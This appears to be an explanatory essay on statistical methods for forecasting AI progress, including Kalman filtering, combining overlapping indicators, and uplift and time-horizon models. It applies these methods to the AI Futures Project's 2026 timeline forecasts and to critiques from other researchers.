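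In quarter t, capability is xₜ and its gain is gₜ. The gain can drift by a random amount uₜ, so progress can speed up or slow down. The third equation relates indicator i's reading, yᵢ,ₜ, to capability l(i) quarters earlier, where l(i) is the indicator's lag. In that equation, aᵢ sets the reading's zero point, bᵢ is how much the reading moves for each unit of capability, and eᵢ,ₜ is noise. Since nobody can observe x, its unit is arbitrary, and the analyst fixes it by setting one of the b values to 1.

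The Kalman filter is a procedure for updating the estimate whenever a new reading arrives. It is easiest to follow if the hidden quantity is simply the log of the pace:

1. Carry the old estimate forward and add the drift to its variance: P = old variance + drift variance.
2. Compute the gain, which is the share of the surprise to believe: K = P/(P + r), where r is the variance of the new reading.
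3. Move the estimate: new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate).
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − K) × P.

Suppose last quarter's estimate was 0.10 in logs, a pace of 1.11, with a variance of 0.02, and drift in the pace typically adds 0.02 to the variance each quarter. P is then 0.04. If a benchmark reading is 0.50, a pace of 1.65, also with a variance of 0.04, the gain is 0.5. The estimate moves halfway to the reading, to 0.30 or a pace of 1.35, and its variance falls to 0.02. A revenue reading of 0 later in the same quarter, with a variance of 0.12, has a gain of 0.02/0.14 = 0.14 and lowers the estimate to 0.26, a pace of 1.29.

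Within a single quarter, the filter is equivalent to precision weighting with the old estimate as one more reading. Over time, it has the advantage of being able to combine monthly prices with yearly patent counts, because it updates only when new data arrive. In a quarter with no data, the estimate stays the same and its variance grows. When a late indicator such as employment arrives, the filter first corrects the estimate for an earlier quarter, then carries the correction forward to the present.

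The drift variance has a large effect on the result. In the example, a variance of 0.005 a quarter makes the filter treat the benchmark reading mostly as noise, and the estimate reaches only 1.29. A variance of 0.10 makes the filter treat it mostly as a real change, and the estimate reaches 1.49. With a few years of data, an analyst can hardly tell these variances apart, so anyone who uses the model should report the result for several variances.

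The model also needs more data than the other methods, since every indicator has its own a, b, lag and noise to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary regression performs very poorly when it combines many forecasts. Extracting a few common factors first has done better, but those factors come from long records of economic data, and most AI indicators go back only a few years. Setting the lags beforehand and fixing the b values from outside evidence removes many of the unknowns.

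A model that combines the indicators through one hidden variable estimates whatever they have in common, which may not be capability. If most of them depend on tasks that a computer can check, the model will track skill at those tasks and treat disagreement from other indicators as noise. Capital spending, prices and revenue all react to a shortage of chips, so the model could also mistake a shortage for a change in capability. A second hidden variable for chip supply would separate the two only if some indicators, such as chip rents, respond much more to one than to the other.

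A more elaborate model does not protect against a bad input either. Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI combined estimates of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic progress. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI 2027 grading, found that Cotra had been close on the first two. But it found that algorithmic progress had been about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed, and that this error, together with smaller ones in the same direction, threw off the whole forecast.

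### Averaging forecasts and multiplying evidence

When two people each give a 70% chance that progress has sped up, the combined probability depends on whether they have seen the same evidence. If both have read the same reports, their answers are two interpretations of the same evidence, and an analyst should average them, which gives 70%. If both started from 50% and each saw a different, independent piece of evidence, the analyst should multiply their odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, so the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, which is a probability of 84%.

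Multiplying likelihood ratios is right for independent evidence but gives false confidence when the sources overlap. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has at least doubled, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three test indices each give a result that is three times as likely if the pace has at least doubled as if it hasn't.

| How the three indices are related | Calculation | Probability that the pace has doubled |
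| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 87% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.6 | 1/4 × 3^1.36 = 1.12 | 53% |
| The same data presented three times | 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |

The middle row uses the formula for shared errors, which counts three indicators with ρ = 0.6 as 1.36 independent ones. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that all three indices have the same reading. An analyst who ignores the overlap and multiplies would report 87% instead of the correct 53%.

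Intervals shrink in the same way, because precision weighting is the multiplication rule applied to bell curves and treats every reading as new evidence. If four news articles report METR's 1.9 and an analyst enters each as a separate estimate with a standard error of 0.16, the combined standard error falls to 0.08 and the interval narrows from 1.4–2.6 to 1.6–2.2, even though the three extra articles add no information.

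An analyst could instead treat the four indicators in the example as rival forecasts and average their whole probability distributions, not just their central estimates. The resulting interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 2.8, because it includes both the uncertainty in each forecast and the disagreement between them. That is too wide if the indicators hold separate evidence. A practical rule is to average the distributions within each family of indicators and multiply them across families that have different sources of error.

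Forecasts of AI are often only partly independent. Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as independent methods, and conclude that their shared shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. But traders in a prediction market can read the surveys and the computing models before they trade, so the market price partly reflects them. Agreement among forecasts made before any of them were published would be stronger evidence.

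The same caution applies when one group uses several methods. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the Automated Coder milestone gave similar answers, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. However, he had picked the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

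## Turning the estimate into a date

A pace of progress does not give a date on its own. A forecaster also needs to know where AI stands now and what level counts as reaching the milestone. For anything that grows exponentially, the three ingredients combine in one formula:

time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone level ÷ present level)

If the estimate of the present level or the milestone level is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. For example, if a milestone is eight doublings away and each takes 4 months, the wait is 32 months. A factor-of-two error in the present level changes the wait by 4 months, while a 25% error in the doubling time changes it by 8 months.

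### What each indicator leaves open

| Indicator | Least certain ingredient | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Milestone level | Nobody knows how long a task AI must handle before a company can do without programmers |
| Uplift | Present level | Estimates for 2026 run from 1.04x to 12x |
| Revenue | Milestone level, then pace | No sales figure corresponds to a particular ability, and growth swings from quarter to quarter |
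| ECI | Milestone level | The scale has no meaning outside its tests |
| Price at fixed performance | Milestone level | Prices date the spread of an old ability, not the arrival of a new one |
| Real capital spending | Milestone level | Nobody knows how much computation the milestone takes |
| Jobs and output per hour | Present level | The figures reflect models that are months or years old |

The growth rate of time horizons is well measured, but the horizon needed for a given milestone is close to a guess. Suppose a company could replace its programmers once AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November corresponds to about 7 hours at 80% success. The milestone is then 8.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in 30 months, in spring 2029.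 If the milestone were one month of work, the date would be spring 2028, and if it were three years, autumn 2029. Lifland and colleagues think it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The present level is also uncertain. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months at METR's pace. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to adjust in the other direction. METR times people who are new to the software, and an employee who knows it well might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks, which would put today's models 12 months further back.

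Wiblin also reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds on about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third, so a company that wants to do without programmers has to wait until models can do the tasks they now always fail.

Revenue has the opposite profile, because accountants can measure its present level almost exactly but its future growth is hard to predict. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's sales grew at a rate that would multiply them 85-fold in a year, and Wiblin points out that at this rate they would equal world output in early 2028. Starting from the same $47 billion in May, tenfold annual growth reaches world output in late 2029 and fivefold annual growth in early 2031. No company can sell that much, so growth must slow, and the forecaster has to guess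 when.

### The uplift model

Uplift has the clearest milestone level. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used it for a simple forecast of Automated Coder, its milestone for the automation of coding. Lifland and colleagues assume that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at the milestone:

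5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.2 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028.

The 2x is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04x from METR's trial as roughly a lower bound, and also considers the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of 1.7x for research work as a whole. Starting from 1.04x, the gain has to double 8.9 times, which takes 44 months and puts the milestone in spring 2030. Starting from 4x, it takes 13 months and puts the milestone in autumn 2027. Using the trial alone rather than the survey alone therefore moves the date back by more than two and a half years.

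The doubling time matters as much. The table shows the date for three values of each. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys after the correction for Mythos Preview, and the 7-month one comes from the gains that METR's respondents remembered.

| Present uplift | Doublings to 20x | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | March 2029 | Spring 2030 | October 2031 |
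| 2x | 4.2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | 2.7 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The milestone level has much less effect on the date. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the level the full AI Futures Model implies, adds only three and a half months.

An analyst can turn such a table into a probability distribution by giving each row and column a weight. Suppose the weights are 10%, 60% and 30% for the three present uplifts, and 25%, 50% and 25% for the three doubling times. Multiplying them gives a 37.5% chance of Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and 75% by mid-2028, with a 10% chance that it comes after February 2029. This assumes the two estimates are independent, but they aren't quite. The 4x and the 3.5 months both come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, so anyone who trusts one should probably give the other more weight, which makes very early dates more likely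 than this calculation gives.

Growth may also speed up as AI starts to improve itself. The next table shows the wait if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The time horizon column uses the one-year milestone.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time horizon (8.2 doublings, the first 3.6 months) | Uplift (4.2 doublings, the first 5 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same length | 30 months | 21 months |
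| 10% shorter | 21 months | 18 months |
| 20% shorter | 15 months | 15 months |

A modest disagreement about the curve moves the time horizon forecast by 15 months and the uplift forecast by 6. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift partly because it has fewer doublings left, so an error in the curve builds up less.

### The full model and its three anchors

The simple formula leaves out much of what drives progress. The AI Futures Model simulates the growth of effective compute and includes AI speeding up the search for better algorithms. In the model, ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The August version put current ECI at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year.

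A part of the model turns capability into coding uplift. It contains three unknowns:

- today's uplift
- how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty for AI
- the capability at which AI can do all of them

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation but never reach it, so people would always do some tasks better than AI.

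Each of the three indicators, or anchors, fixes the last unknown. For the time horizon, the forecaster guesses the horizon that corresponds to Automated Coder, and the model finds the capability at which the trend reaches that horizon. Revenue works the same way, with a guess about the leading company's sales. For uplift, the forecaster instead enters the current doubling time. If uplift is rising quickly with each ECI point, AI must be close to doing all the tasks, so the milestone must be near.

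The forecast is a weighted mixture of the three results. Suppose uplift gives a 40% chance of Automated Coder by the end of 2027, the time horizon gives 20% and revenue gives 30%. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the mixture gives 34%. Each forecaster chooses the weights and then adjusts the result by judgement. Lifland moves the date later to allow for unknown faults in the model. The same adjustment had helped with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland's own median was 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

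In August, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors. Using three anchors protects against a bad guess about a single milestone level, but they share nearly everything else. The same person chose the inputs, much of the evidence came from Anthropic, and all three dates depend on the same projection of computing power, which Halstead says nobody had updated since December 2025.

The uplift, time horizon and revenue anchors also rely on the same ECI trend. At 15 points a year, 21 months of progress puts Automated Coder at about 188 points. If ECI rose twice as fast, all three anchors would reach that level in under 11 months. An error in the ECI trend would therefore move all three dates together, and they would still agree.

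There is also no outside evidence of how high revenue will be when Automated Coder arrives. Lifland and colleagues expect the leading company's sales to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, the $65 billion run rate that Sacra estimated for July would reach $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion by spring 2028. Revenue therefore gives the same date as uplift only if Automated Coder arrives at about that level of sales. A forecaster who expected it at $300 billion would get mid-2027 instead, and no data yet favour one figure over the other.

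Kokotajlo mentions another check, which compares the actual pace of progress with the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. These dates depend on the scenario's own date for the milestone, which came from the same forecasters. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the dates would have meant rewriting much of the story. The check therefore still depends partly on Kokotajlo's opinion from 2024.

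All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a prediction of what will actually happen also has to allow for pauses and regulation. If the model gives a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027, and there is an independent 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, the chance falls to 45%.

### How the forecast moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
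| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New model with smaller speed-ups before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster time horizon trend |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

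*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December model, which predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of that delay comes from assuming that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the change. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-success time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

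The simple formula can show which change mattered more. If the 80% horizon is 3 hours, the wait is 60 months with the old inputs. The shorter doubling time alone cuts it to 44 months, and the lower milestone then cuts it to 38. The new pace therefore shortened the wait more than twice as much as the new milestone did, and it was also better supported. The model gives earlier dates than the formula because its time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The same update mentions that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than the group did, but gives this little weight because many other researchers expect it later.

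In November the group also changed the milestone from Automated Coder to a harder one, a superhuman AI researcher. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on reaching a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November every forecaster involved thought it likely in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

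A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should move the median later about as often as earlier, because the forecast should already include any predictable change. The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its errors have gone both ways. But the model's date moved several years later in December and more than a year earlier by spring. The model was very sensitive to each new piece of evidence, and its next revision could easily be as large.

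### Filtering simulated futures

In November, Lifland and colleagues had to fit an observation into a model that had given it almost no probability. They inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They got this figure by dividing the doubled pace of progress by the 1.2x pace that would remain without AI.

The method is called filtering, or conditioning. The program draws a value for each uncertain input, simulates the future that follows, and repeats this many times. The analyst then throws away every simulated future that does not match the new observation and uses the rest to estimate the date.

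Suppose that in August the uplift model has a present uplift of 2x and a doubling time equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7 months. By November, uplift would be 3x, 2.5x or 2.3x respectively. If a reliable measurement in November shows 3x, only the 3-month doubling time fits, and the estimated date of reaching 20x moves from spring 2028 to September 2027. The measurement changes the date mainly by changing the estimated pace, since three months of progress is a small part of the way to 20x.

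In the full model, fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's simulated futures reached a speed-up of 1.7x by November. Among the futures that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues then also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because futures already at 1.2x in May had sped up more gradually than most of the others.

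This kind of filter is fragile when so few futures pass it, because those that do have extreme inputs, and these may not be the inputs that are extreme in reality. In the typical future that passes, AI already matched the median human researcher's judgement in September 2026, because the model can't produce so large a speed-up otherwise. If the real speed-up came from something else, such as faster coding or more computing power, that assumption makes the date too early.

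If a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation is also evidence against the model. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a better model would have given the observation a 30% chance. The probability that the model is badly wrong then rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.036), or about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault themselves and reached no firm conclusion.

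METR's figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If we still assume AI's share is 80%, the part due to AI could be anywhere from 1.2x to 2.1x, and more of the simulated futures, including slower ones, would fit the observation.

### The November methods

Because they did not fully trust the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues set simpler methods beside it.

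| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027, if software progress can sustain itself |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
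| Staff-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method concerns research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, which the group measures in standard deviations of human researchers. If taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, it rises by 6 a year when progress is twice as fast. At the faster rate, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would match a researcher 3 standard deviations above the median, about one in 740, by March 2027. An AI that started one standard deviation lower would take until May. The group gets July and September, one with uncertainty in the inputs and the other without, and both dates assume that progress does not accelerate further.

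The latest date, mid-2028, comes from the method that leaves out acceleration, which makes the date too late, and relies on staff reports, whose errors probably make it too early. It is hard to say which error is larger. The other dates fall within about ten months of each other, but most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of Anthropic, so if the company's figures overstate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early.

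The filtered model's date is near enough to check soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz adds that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can produce very different dates, as the table of shrinking doublings above shows.

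### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first, but argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the November forecasts give AI too much credit for the speed-up. METR ruled out training computation as the cause, but not the computation that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24x as fast. Removing that from the 1.7x credited to AI would leave about 1.35x.

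Tadepalli expects that Anthropic did add computation for experiments, because faster researchers can use more of it. If so, AI is still an indirect cause of the extra speed. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, the company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. The 98% figure fits a rule by which a team's output grows with the square root of its headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times as many people. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to use the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies an uplift of only 1.3x.

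The two figures have different baselines, because OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 1.95x, close to Kokotajlo's August estimate. Entering each figure in the simple uplift model, counting from October 2026 with a doubling time of 5 months, shows how much the date depends on which one is used.

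| Present uplift | Source | Date of 20x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12x | Polls of Anthropic's staff | February 2027 |
| 7x | The figure Tadepalli disputes | June 2027 |
| 1.95x | OpenAI's survey, adjusted for GPT-5.2 | Summer 2028 |
| 1.3x | OpenAI's survey as Tadepalli reads it | Spring 2029 |

These uplifts cover research work in general, and uplift in coding is probably higher, so the dates for Automated Coder may be somewhat earlier.

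A separate objection, from Tadepalli, is that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, while people who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data that exists only outside AI companies.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the November model to see how much this could matter. It separates two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which a company can check. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project's model has research judgement improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both kinds do, AI that beats top experts arrives in June 2027, close to the group's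 own median of July. If the kind that is hard to check improves by only 0.5 a year, it arrives in February 2029.

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and there is little evidence to test it. Lifland and colleagues cite early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement, but the tasks had checkable answers. Designing evaluations requires something closer to the kind of judgement in dispute, and METR's ratings of the evaluations that models design rose within a year from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it.

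Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, he gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo, who debates him there, puts it above 50%.

They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity. In that scenario, better AI finds better algorithms, which make still better AI, and this continues for many orders of magnitude with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. If chips and data limit progress, faster research brings smaller and smaller gains until companies have built more data centres and put AI to work in more places. Nordhaus similarly argues that an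 economy cannot grow faster than its scarcest inputs allow. One such limit is the number of machines that print the most advanced chips, which Wiblin reports is growing by only about 20% a year.

A median can also hide the shape of a forecast. Erdil's 20% chance over 2027 and 2028 is about 11% a year, but going from there to 50% by 2040 takes only about 4% a year. The 20% and 50% figures refer to slightly different events, but together they describe a forecast in which either software progress soon starts to speed itself up, or automation has to wait for slower growth in chips and data.

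Kokotajlo replies that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, with slightly better than even odds for 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a great deal once they do. On this view, the limits Erdil stresses, such as how much data today's models need to learn something, will disappear fairly quickly, because overcoming them is itself a research problem. METR's assessment supports the claim that research is speeding up, but it can't show how far the process would go with a fixed supply of chips, which is where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree.

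The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year the estimate would have been at least most of a decade. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reader objected that AI had shown nothing like this in their daily work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and that this limits their use in ordinary offices. But Patel's forecast only requires them to be good enough at AI research to produce successors that are good office workers.

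For the end of 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. The gap between their views is smaller than their dates suggest. Erdil gives Kokotajlo's view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would bring Erdil to even odds. A year in which Anthropic's pace kept rising while its computing power grew no faster than planned might be evidence that strong.
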